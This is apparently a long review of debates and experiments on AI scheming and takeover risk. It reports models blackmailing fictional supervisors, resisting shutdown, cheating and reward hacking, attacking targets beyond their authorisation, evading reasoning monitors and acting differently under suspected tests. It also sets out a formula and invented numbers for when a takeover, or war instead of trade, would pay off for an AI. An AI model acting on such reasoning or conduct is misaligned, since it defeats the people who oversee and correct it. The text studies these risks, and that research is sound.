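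Some defenders of the counting argument reply that Belrose and Pope should have counted the network settings that produce each function, rather than the functions themselves. Suppose a description has ten binary digits. A simple rule that takes up three of them leaves seven free, so 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, descriptions express that rule. A complicated rule that takes up nine leaves one free, so only two descriptions express it. A randomly chosen description is 64 times as likely to express the simple rule. By this count, networks should learn addition rather than a table of arbitrary answers, because addition is simpler.

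This protects the counting argument from the arithmetic example, but the argument now depends on whether schemers are simple in the relevant sense. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that they are, because "pursue some goal or other" is a shorter specification than "be helpful", and a schemer with any goal would give the right answers in training. The commenter concedes that scheming takes extra computation, since the model has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. The counting argument would also have almost no force for models that weren't capable of scheming.

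Belrose and Pope also doubt that AI systems will have a separate internal goal that training could set to almost anything. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second network rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If it generated more plans, it would exploit quirks in the ratings, perhaps by telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate, rather than blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. The example illustrates how optimisation can lead to useless behaviour instead of cunning. But people form explicit goals and plan towards them, so a system that could do a person's long-term work might too.

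The CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin, offers some evidence for both sides. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of training levels was enough to correct the agent. In principle, it could have learned many bizarre rules that also fitted those levels. But the correction worked on an agent that couldn't have pretended to want the coin. Carlsmith argues in his reply to Belrose and Pope that a schemer pursues the same hidden goal in training and afterwards, so good generalisation doesn't by itself show that training avoids schemers.

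Belrose and Pope are right that we can infer little from the number of possible goals without knowing which goals training favours. But refuting an argument for scheming only leaves the probability of scheming uncertain, so their figure of 0.1 per cent needs positive evidence that training disfavours schemers. They sketch such evidence only briefly, noting for example that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change.

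### Whether small misalignment becomes catastrophic

Thorstad accepts that misspecified rewards and misgeneralised goals will produce some misalignment, and that it may go undetected. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would already be misaligned. Takeover would require a much larger error, and he describes two possibilities. A system might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value some other goal so highly that achieving it would outweigh that harm. He argues that nobody has shown why ordinary training errors should become this large.

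Thorstad discusses Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent system that is asked to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours in order to test treatments. He thinks this danger applies to systems whose goals are given as crude formulas. When he gave the same goal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and asked whether it would infect everybody, it refused and explained that its purpose would be to reduce suffering. He also expects wrong generalisations to become rarer and milder as systems train on a wider range of situations, and observes that no known case comes close to what the takeover argument requires.

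GPT-4o's answer shows that the model could describe the right conduct, but it is weaker evidence of how a model would act with real power. As Häggström argued about paperclip maximisers, a system can understand a moral reason without acting on it. This gap between understanding and acting is clearer in later models. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, reports that the company's Claude models sometimes blackmailed fictional employees in laboratory tests to avoid shutdown, and that models from the other major developers often did the same.

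Amodei describes another experiment that bears on whether small faults grow. Anthropic told a model not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. The model cheated, then behaved destructively in other ways. Amodei attributes this to the model having adopted the character of a "bad person". Anthropic solved the problem by telling the model to cheat whenever it could, so that cheating no longer implied bad character.

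So one narrow fault can spread, which counts against the hope that broader training simply shrinks errors. But the spread depended on the wording of an instruction, and developers who knew about the spread could reverse it. Neither experiment shows that a model would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Thorstad's objection therefore still holds against anyone who infers catastrophic misalignment from misalignment alone, but his point that capable models understand what people mean is now less reassuring.

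### Amodei's essay and his critics

Amodei draws a middle conclusion from this evidence. He rejects the view that training will inevitably lead powerful AI to seek power, and denies that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". As he presents it, the usual argument is that a model trained on many different tasks will learn that power helps with all of them, and so will seek power in the world too. He thinks this treats a vague argument about incentives as a proof, and that people who don't work with AI every day underestimate how often such neat arguments turn out wrong.

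According to Amodei, one hidden assumption in the case for AI takeover is that a model will single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal by whatever means work. He says Anthropic's research suggests that models instead absorb a wide range of humanlike characters, or "personas", from the text they learn to predict, and that later training mostly selects among them. Later training can also teach a model how to carry out its tasks, so the model need not work out every method from the goal alone.

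Amodei still considers the danger real, because a humanlike character can be a bad one. A model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, take a moral idea to a murderous extreme, or have a power-hungry temperament. Training is complicated enough to produce many such problems, some of which might become obvious only afterwards. He also doubts that well-behaved systems would reliably restrain the others, since developers share training methods and their systems might therefore fail together. That weakens Andrew's hope for loyal machines. Amodei believes that humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

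In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls Amodei's account of the pessimists a straw man. He quotes Yudkowsky's reply that a superintelligence that wanted a hundred different things would be just as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips, which writers use as the example because it is easier to explain. Mowshowitz adds that power is also useful to an agent with complicated goals, and that he expects a sufficiently advanced AI to outgrow the psychological complexity of current models.

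Yudkowsky is right that a longer list of goals isn't necessarily safer. A machine that wants paperclips, staples and giant clocks has no more use for people than one that wants only paperclips. But it does matter whether any of the goals concern people. On the instrumental convergence page of the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the imagined superintelligence may care about ten million strange things, none of which would be best fulfilled by happy, free humans. Most of the argument depends on that last claim. Amodei misdescribes the pessimists' premise when he says it requires a single goal, but his evidence about humanlike personas is a serious reason to doubt their claim about what the goals would be.

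Mowshowitz also quotes Harlan Stewart, who complains that AI companies reverse the burden of proof by demanding conclusive evidence of catastrophe before they change course. This is a strong objection to using uncertainty to justify building AI. It doesn't support the claim that takeover is inevitable, because anyone who claims certainty has to prove it.

A better defence of the pessimistic view accepts much of what Amodei observes. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, agrees that models which get their abilities by imitating people are not ruthless by default, but he thinks imitation can't take them far beyond what people already know. He imagines a test in which millions of AI systems are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years and must build new sciences and industries without outside help, as humans did. He argues that they could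 do this only through a process that selects ideas and actions by their results. He expects that either someone will add such a process to language models or a different kind of AI will overtake them, and that in both cases the AI will be ruthless unless researchers invent a way to prevent it.

One reader replied that people also choose actions for their results and are not usually ruthless, so a good enough imitation of human learning might preserve restraint as well as inventiveness. Byrnes agrees that evolution gave humans social instincts that restrain them, but says nobody knows how to build the equivalent. Reinforcement learning already makes up a growing part of training, which challenges his view that present models owe almost all their ability to imitation. His warning also becomes more relevant if reinforcement learning gradually displaces the humanlike motives that pretraining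 supplies, though nobody has yet shown that it must.

### Designs meant to be safe

Several researchers have proposed systems that would avoid the problem by design. The most direct approach is to build something that isn't an agent. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would develop theories to explain its observations and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals to pursue in the world. People could use it for research, or ask it how likely another AI's proposed action was to cause harm and block the action if the probability was too high. The main difficulty is preventing people from turning it into an agent. A short program could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve some goal and then carry out the answer, and people who wanted an agent would have a strong reason to write such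 a program.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini accept building AI systems as agents but want people to be able to read the agents' goals. They argued in 2023 that language agents reduce the risk of catastrophe. A language agent is a program that stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences and uses a language model to reason about them. Its owner can state a goal in English instead of expressing it as a reward, and can read the plan before the agent acts. The weak point is the language model, which has learned its own habits in training and may not reason as its sentences suggest. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which the correct answer to every earlier question in a prompt was "A". The models then answered "A" when it was wrong and gave plausible explanations that never mentioned the pattern.

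Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes that designers build some objectives permanently into the machine. The machine would predict the consequences of its possible actions and choose the actions that best satisfied its objectives, including ones meant to keep it safe. If this worked, training could not replace the built-in objectives with others. But designers would still have to write objectives that remained safe under powerful optimisation, which brings back the problem of reward misspecification. Byrnes argues that LeCun's plan doesn't solve this problem, because a planner told that human happiness is good might decide to drug people by force.

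Another proposal, from Elliott Thornley, is meant to keep an agent from resisting shutdown. The agent would have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Suppose a coffee machine of this kind might be switched off at noon or left on until evening. Disabling the switch would take effort that it could spend making coffee, so it would make slightly less coffee whether it stopped at noon or ran until evening. Since it doesn't prefer a longer run to a shorter one, it gains nothing in return and leaves the switch alone. Developers would still have to train these unusual preferences into a real system and make sure that they survived in new situations. The agent could also do harm before anyone switched it off.

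Goldstein and Pamela Robinson go further in *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, proposing a system whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its makers would arrange for it to reach this goal by completing a useful task, and if it gained the power to escape their control, it would use that power to turn itself off. The obvious risk is that it finds a quicker way to make people shut it down, such as threatening them or behaving dangerously.

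In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill suggests making AI systems averse to risk, so that a misaligned one would rather accept a modest, certain payment than gamble on taking over. As an invented example, suppose people offer a system 1 per cent of the world's resources, while rebelling would give it a 5 per cent chance of winning everything and otherwise leave it with nothing. A system that values resources in proportion to their amount values the offer at 0.01 and rebellion at 0.05, so it rebels. A risk-averse system that values resources by their square root values the offer at 0.1 and rebellion at 0.05, so it takes the deal. But it would rebel if its chance of winning rose above 10 per cent, so the protection weakens as systems become more capable. The approach also requires the system to believe that people will keep their side of the deal.

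### From a safe design to the designs people use

A single design that was both superintelligent and safe would refute the claim that any superintelligence would take over, however it was built. None of these proposals has done so yet, because nobody has built a superintelligence. To defend the claim, however, someone would have to find a fault in every possible design, and the proposals show where those faults would have to be. The difficulties described above are mostly engineering problems, and nobody has proved that they can't be solved.

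Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their thesis to present methods, so Bengio's and LeCun's designs could succeed without refuting it. A safe language agent that relied on an ordinary language model would be a much more direct counterexample.

A working safe design also wouldn't settle whether any superintelligence people actually build would take over, because developers might not use that design or might use it alongside dangerous ones. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares agree with LeCun that current models are hard to steer and that giving them agency would be crazy, but point out that companies are doing it anyway. One of their examples is Truth Terminal, a language model whose operator ran it in a continuous loop and let it post on Twitter whatever it produced.

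## Experiments on trained models

Researchers can directly test part of the dispute about training by putting a trained model in an invented situation where disobeying or deceiving people would help it finish a task, and recording what it does. They can count these acts fairly easily, but the motive is harder to identify, because behaviour that looks like self-preservation may come from a confusing instruction or from the model treating the situation as a puzzle.

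In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes an argument that uses such tests to predict catastrophe. The argument goes from evidence that some current models resist shutdown in some situations to the claim that some future models will too unless people intervene substantially, and then to the conclusion that some of those models will probably resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad expects even critics to accept that resistance exists and will continue, but he thinks the evidence falls well short of supporting the conclusion about catastrophe.

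### Blackmail in a fictional company

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also published a system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. In one test, Anthropic gave the model access to fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The software developer Simon Willison quotes, in *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4 would "often" attempt blackmail in such scenarios.

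Anthropic then tested 16 models in simulated companies to see whether this was peculiar to its own. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), the researchers gave each model a harmless goal, such as a vague instruction to serve American interests, along with invented sensitive information and tools for sending email. In some cases the company's new direction conflicted with that goal. Every model showed some form of "agentic misalignment", the researchers' term for an AI agent working against the organisation that uses it.

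None of the goals was malicious, so the result fits the idea that an ordinary goal can give a system a reason to do harm. The strongest rival explanation is that the design of the scenarios led to the behavior. The models behaved this way when they had no ethical option. An email about a shutdown next to one about an affair also resembles the opening of a thriller, and a system trained to continue text may simply be continuing the plot. This would be expected if models are collections of humanlike characters, as Amodei describes them.

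A model that acts out a blackmail plot with a working email account does as much damage as one that means it, but the explanation affects when to expect trouble. If the behaviour depends on dramatic cues, it should be rare in ordinary offices, whereas a model protecting its goal would misbehave wherever that helped. We can't estimate from the simulations how often blackmail would occur in real companies, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke it rather than sampling them from real working life.

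### Resisting shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, used a more ordinary situation. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

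The researchers then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told that it should accept shutdown even if this interrupted its work. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers told it that this instruction took priority over all others.

Thorstad finds the high initial rates unsurprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He adds that carrying on would not have caused significant harm, that this was a single study of a single task, and that the persistent resistance came mostly from one of the thirteen models. The three most capable models resisted often, which is still worrying because the takeover argument concerns systems more capable than these. But two of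 the three almost always complied once the researchers told them to, so being more capable did not make them resist more persistently.

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined whether unclear instructions could explain the results. The team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each of several conditions. It applied a stricter standard than Palisade had, counting a run as a failure unless the model immediately issued the command that would shut it down, even if the model only looked around first and then complied.

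| What Gemini 2.5 Pro knew | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| It had to finish the maths task, and the shutdown notice came without warning | 7% |
| A shutdown notice might come, and it should comply | 84% |
| Shutdown took priority over every other instruction, and it should go on issuing the command | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after somebody wiped it | 100% |
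| The shutdown would come only after it had finished the task | 100% |

The team also ran o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, 500 times each under the conditions in the last three rows, and both always complied. When Gemini failed to comply after a warning, its written reasoning mentioned the need to finish the task or save its progress. The team concluded that the environment offers little evidence of a survival drive and better evidence of the risk of accidents, in which a system misreads what people want. It did not claim that its wording would work everywhere. Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well than the team's, even in the same environment.

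One commenter on the post objected that the worry had never been about a survival drive. The commenter argued that the models had worked out that a shutdown would stop them finishing their task, and that the clear instruction to accept shutdown merely outweighed this reasoning. The same reasoning makes self-preservation useful for almost any goal. The commenter also doubted that developers could list every harmful shortcut in advance, since an instruction to accept shutdown would not stop a model from reporting its user to the government, for example. A member of the team replied that resisting shutdown to finish an assigned task is different from having learned a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the experiment gave no evidence of such a tendency.

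The commenter is right about the argument, since Russell's coffee machine has no survival drive either and protects its off switch only because of the coffee. But the experiment also shows that a small change can alter the outcome. A clear instruction had the same effect on these models as the small value for leaving the switch alone had on the coffee machine. To support a prediction of takeover, researchers would need cases in which a model understood what people wanted and overrode it to pursue its goal. Grok 4's remaining 2 per cent comes closest, but Google DeepMind did not try its clearer wording on that model.

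### Cheating that spreads

In other experiments, researchers change a model's training and observe how its behavior changes. Anthropic's 2025 work on reward hacking studied models that earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In one of its experiments, which Amodei describes, learning to cheat led a model to wider misconduct. The wider misconduct stopped when Anthropic changed the instruction and told the model to cheat.

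This result better supports the view that disobedience causes broader misalignment than the view that pursuing reward does. The new instruction left the model free to cheat and changed only whether cheating broke a rule, so cheating alone can't have caused the destructive behaviour.

### Going beyond the authorised target

In several tests in 2026, models had permission to attack some computers but not others. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes work by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, which asked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic to find hidden text inside simulated computer systems, under clear rules about how to do so. All five sometimes used shortcuts or prohibited actions. Claude Mythos Preview did so least often, in 7.8 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.4 most often, in 14.1 per cent (67 of 475).

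With 475 runs, chance alone could move GPT-5.4's rate by about 3 percentage points in either direction, so it is hard to distinguish from the 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol or the 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5. Hacking exercises also reward finding unexpected ways in, so a model may treat a rule as another obstacle to get around. That would explain the cheating without assuming that the model wants power, though a system with this habit would be dangerous to use on real networks.

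In September 2026 UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The institute tested a pre-release version and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on targets outside the task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

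OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. According to a blog post by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. In the system card, OpenAI calls Astra better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because the tests offered different temptations, but someone who had seen only one set would have wrongly predicted the other.

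Skill may account for part of Astra's higher rate in UK AISI's simulation. Suppose, for example, that both models began an unauthorised attack in 30 per cent of runs, and that Astra finished nearly all of its attacks but Sol only a fifth. Their rates of completed attacks would then be close to the real ones, even though the models were equally willing to attack. The models may also have misunderstood which targets were off limits. OpenAI notes that unclear rules about internet use may have contributed to an incident in July, when agents in a UK AISI test reached real systems. However, Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the institute saw Astra go out of scope in a minority of cases even when the task made the scope explicit. Ambiguity therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it seemed to be in Google DeepMind's shutdown tests.

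The simulation ran with the classifiers off, so it measured the model's own restraint. An ordinary customer would also run into those filters. The model's attacks served a task that people had assigned. According to IT Brief UK, the institute took a similar view of the July incident, saying the agent was persistently pursuing its assigned objective. These tests are therefore evidence that capable models will ignore limits to finish a job, but they provide very little evidence that the models have long-term aims of their own.

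### Consistent preferences and inconsistent failures

To take over, an AI system would have to pursue roughly the same goal for a long time. The findings of two recent studies seem to conflict on whether AI systems are becoming more consistent in the goals they pursue.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome x has an average utility μ<sub>x</sub> and a variance σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup>, and the probability of choosing x over y is

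P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>y</sub><sup>2</sup>)),

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x averages 1 point more than y and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Such utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, in which they prefer outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all trios, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results, as an expected-utility maximiser would. When they answered freely instead of picking from two options, the largest models named their highest-utility outcome more than 60 per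 cent of the time.

The models' preferences give mixed support to the takeover argument. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, as the argument about goal preservation predicts. But with some exceptions, they were also more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, and their liking for non-coercive power did not increase with size. Mazeika and colleagues say that none of this indicates that current models actively resist changes to their values.

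The main alternative explanation is that the study measured consistent answers rather than consistent aims. The models learned from overlapping text, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is why larger models have similar preferences. A model could reliably report the preferences of a typical assistant character without ever organising a long project around them. Combining answers from many repetitions also hides some of the variation between individual answers.

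Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied that variation. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but its average answer is 10, so all of the error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

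Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance between attempts. This was partly because hard questions take longer, but even among attempts at the same question, variance made up a larger share of the errors in the longer ones. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 answered differently almost every time.

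Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a mathematical target. Larger networks learned what the target was faster than they learned to keep moving towards it. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

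The two studies can both be right, because a system can rank outcomes consistently in a questionnaire and still fail to stay on course during a long task. That weakness matters a great deal for a takeover. In an invented example, a plan has 1,000 steps and the system has a 1 per cent chance of departing from it at each one. It would complete the plan about four times in 100,000 attempts. If it noticed and corrected nine in ten of these errors, it would complete the plan 37 per cent of the time.

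Incoherence protects people only while systems are bad at correcting themselves. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts reduced variance, although a system acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. Developers also have good reason to make models reliable over long tasks, because customers want reliable agents. The study did not test the case pessimists have in mind, in which the training objective is wrong. It used tasks for which the researchers saw no meaningful flaw in the objective, and they worry that if the objective were flawed, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve.

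### Changing the behaviour

Further training can also change how models behave. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations the training examples didn't cover. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used an AI agent to reduce several faults in language models, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

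In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, reward hacking and power-seeking. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours searching the literature, inventing training methods and testing them on a small open model. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap to perfect behaviour it closed, so a method that raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 closed half the gap. They combined the results of several tests, and a method that failed to improve on even one test scored zero overall.

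The leading method for each failure also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always did better than no treatment in simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, against 20 per cent for human researchers. Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a fair comparison, because the 28 human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

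The target models in these experiments had only 2 to 7 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than a frontier model has. Chen and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's alignment score to 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent the released model reached after Anthropic's full alignment training.

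Along with the improvements, treatment for each of the ten failures made the small models worse at following instructions, in five cases by between 9.5 and 12 percentage points. Drops of that size fell within the margin of error, so they passed the study's check on general ability. The automated researchers also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. Monitors caught these cases, and none of the reported results came from them.

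This is good evidence against the view that training cannot remove a bad tendency once a model has it, but much weaker evidence about the systems in Carlsmith's argument. The tests for power-seeking relied largely on text-based adventure games, and the target model had 3 billion parameters and was far from a strategically aware planner. The method also needs a failure that someone has noticed and can measure, whereas a schemer in Carlsmith's sense would do well on the tests and keep its hidden goal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to optimise against when failures are rare or unknown, and they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

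### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that people are testing it, can distort results in either direction. A model may resist a shutdown notice more readily if it takes the notice for part of a game. Google DeepMind found signs of this in Gemini's written reasoning. In 33 per cent of the runs where Gemini failed to comply, the reasoning mentioned that the notice might be part of the challenge. When the team had warned Gemini in advance, there were fewer failures, but 89 per cent of them included this reasoning.

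A model may also behave better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80 per cent of an experiment's runs, researchers will see misbehaviour in only 2 per cent of them. Training against those failures could reduce misbehaviour or make the model better at spotting tests. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of evaluations. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if researchers can detect that awareness.

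Detection depends largely on reading a model's written reasoning, which is how Google DeepMind diagnosed Gemini. OpenAI found that models like Astra could evade the monitors that read this reasoning, mostly in tests where OpenAI had instructed them to try. Futurum adds that Astra's written reasoning is shorter and more compressed than Sol's, which leaves monitors less to examine. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal the severe misalignment it later found when its models attacked real systems during cyber evaluations. Anthropic has since added a test in which the permitted targets offer no solution. Test results for one agent may not apply to a group, since Anthropic also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

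A single counterexample can refute the claim that trained models never turn on the people they work for, if a model blackmails a supervisor, or the claim that every capable system with a task will always resist shutdown, if a model reliably accepts it. Neither result shows how often future systems will misbehave. Even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 runs without a failure do not rule out a low failure rate. A model that failed 0.3 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 1,000, and at that rate a million similar situations would produce about 3,000 failures.

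More runs would narrow the estimate for the model and wording tested, but that estimate may not hold for later models, which have different training, abilities and opportunities. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the rate of unauthorised action rose more than fourfold in UK AISI's simulation but fell from 48 per cent to zero in OpenAI's own tests.

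## Capability tests and real incidents

An AI system that sought lasting control over humanity would also need the ability to gain it. Carlsmith's fifth premise, that some power-seeking would permanently disempower nearly everyone, depends on what such systems could do while people, and perhaps other AI systems, tried to stop them.

Discussions of this premise often fail to distinguish intelligence, skill, resources and power. Intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and plan across many subjects. Skill is the ability to do a particular task, such as finding flaws in software. Resources are what a system can use, including computers, money and machinery. Power is the ability to decide what happens to people even when they object. A system can have one of these without the others. A model might be excellent at designing drugs but have no laboratory. If it copied itself onto rented computers,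 it would have more resources, but nobody would have to obey it.

Most capability tests measure skill. To turn skill into control, a system would have to acquire resources and then use them against people who could cancel its passwords, freeze its accounts or cut its electricity. Warwick mostly equated intelligence with the power to dominate, which leaves out these steps.

### When an attempt would be rational

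In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) treats takeover as a choice and asks when an AI system would have good reason to make it. He assumes that the system judges its chances of success fairly accurately. It must be able to make plans, its behaviour must follow from them, and it must stick to them. It must also consider plans for taking over.

The system must also aim to cause some outcome in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be useful. A machine that has five minutes to deliver a coffee gains nothing from a takeover that would take a month. Carlsmith considers this requirement a weak point in the usual arguments. People will probably train AI systems for tasks like making money over the next year, which gives the systems a reason to have goals that extend over the next year, but not over the whole future of the universe.

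Even a system that meets all these conditions has to prefer taking over to the best thing it could do otherwise. Carlsmith names five factors that decide this. Let B be the value the system places on its best alternative to takeover, and S the value it places on the world it would control if it succeeded. Let I be the cost, by its own standards, of what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing. Let F be the value it places on having tried and failed, and p its chance of success. Carlsmith describes the factors in words, but a simple way to combine them is that the system attempts a takeover when

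p × (S − I) + (1 − p) × F > B.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that B is 90, S is 100, and I and F are both 0. The system should try only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If having to lie and kill lowers the value of trying by 5, the threshold rises to about 95 per cent. If it lowers the value by 10 or more, no chance of success is high enough. But a system with a much more ambitious goal might value success at 1,000. If it had no scruples, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 9 per cent.

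Carlsmith uses this framework to reinterpret the classic argument for AI risk, which he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He thinks the argument relies heavily on the assumption that some AI systems will be able to take over very easily, by a wide variety of methods and with a very high probability of success. In an example he takes from Bostrom, a machine that has to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. This makes sense only if attempting a takeover has almost no downside. If the machine is already 99.9 per cent sure of its paperclip, and people would destroy the paperclip after a failed takeover, even a 1 per cent risk of failure is reason enough not to try.

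If takeover is assumed to be easy, the system's scruples also become less of an obstacle. A system trained not to lie or kill can probably find a route to power that avoids whatever it counts as lying or killing, if it has a great many routes to choose from. If its only routes involve breaking into data centres and deceiving people, developers have much less to guard against, and Carlsmith thinks that even fairly imprecise training against such behaviour might be enough. Having many routes also lets the system choose a kind of takeover it finds attractive. Someone might happily accept rule over a peaceful and flourishing kingdom, but not want to rule it if the only way to get it was to destroy it with nuclear weapons.

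Carlsmith still writes that if some AI systems really could take over that easily, the situation "seems extremely scary". He also allows that a system could end up taking over without having set out to. It might seek a little more freedom, then more resources, then better odds of survival, as many ambitious people have done. Such a system might never consider a takeover while the risks were still high enough to deter it.

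### Trade and conflict

One factor in Carlsmith's framework is how well an AI system could do without taking over. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett argues that even an AI with very odd goals could do quite well. It could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services, and lawfully buy a huge number of paperclips. He argues that war would be wasteful by comparison, and risky, because everyone whose plans it threatened, including other AI systems, would have a reason to fight back. Barnett also doubts that AI systems would unite against humans. He expects any future war for control of the world to be between coalitions that each include both people and AI systems.

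Barnett anticipates the reply that powerful agents with different values always have a reason to seize control from one another. He thinks this argument proves too much, because almost nobody on Earth fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him.

Another participant, Erich Grunewald, responds with the example of the Neanderthals. Violence against them took effort and was risky for modern humans, who had no single leader and often fought among themselves. Trade was presumably possible. The Neanderthals still died out, and Grunewald thinks this was largely because of what modern humans did. Barnett accepts that one population sometimes displaces another this way, but denies that a more intelligent population does so by default whenever its values differ from the other's.

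Whether trade beats conflict depends on how unequal the two sides are. Suppose lawful trade would leave AI systems with 60 per cent of the world's resources, while a war would destroy 20 per cent and give the winner the rest. If losing would leave the AI systems with nothing, war is better for them only when their chance of winning is above 75 per cent. Trade is clearly better between rough equals, but with a 99 per cent chance of winning, the AI systems could expect about 79 per cent of the world's resources from war, compared with 60 per cent from trade.

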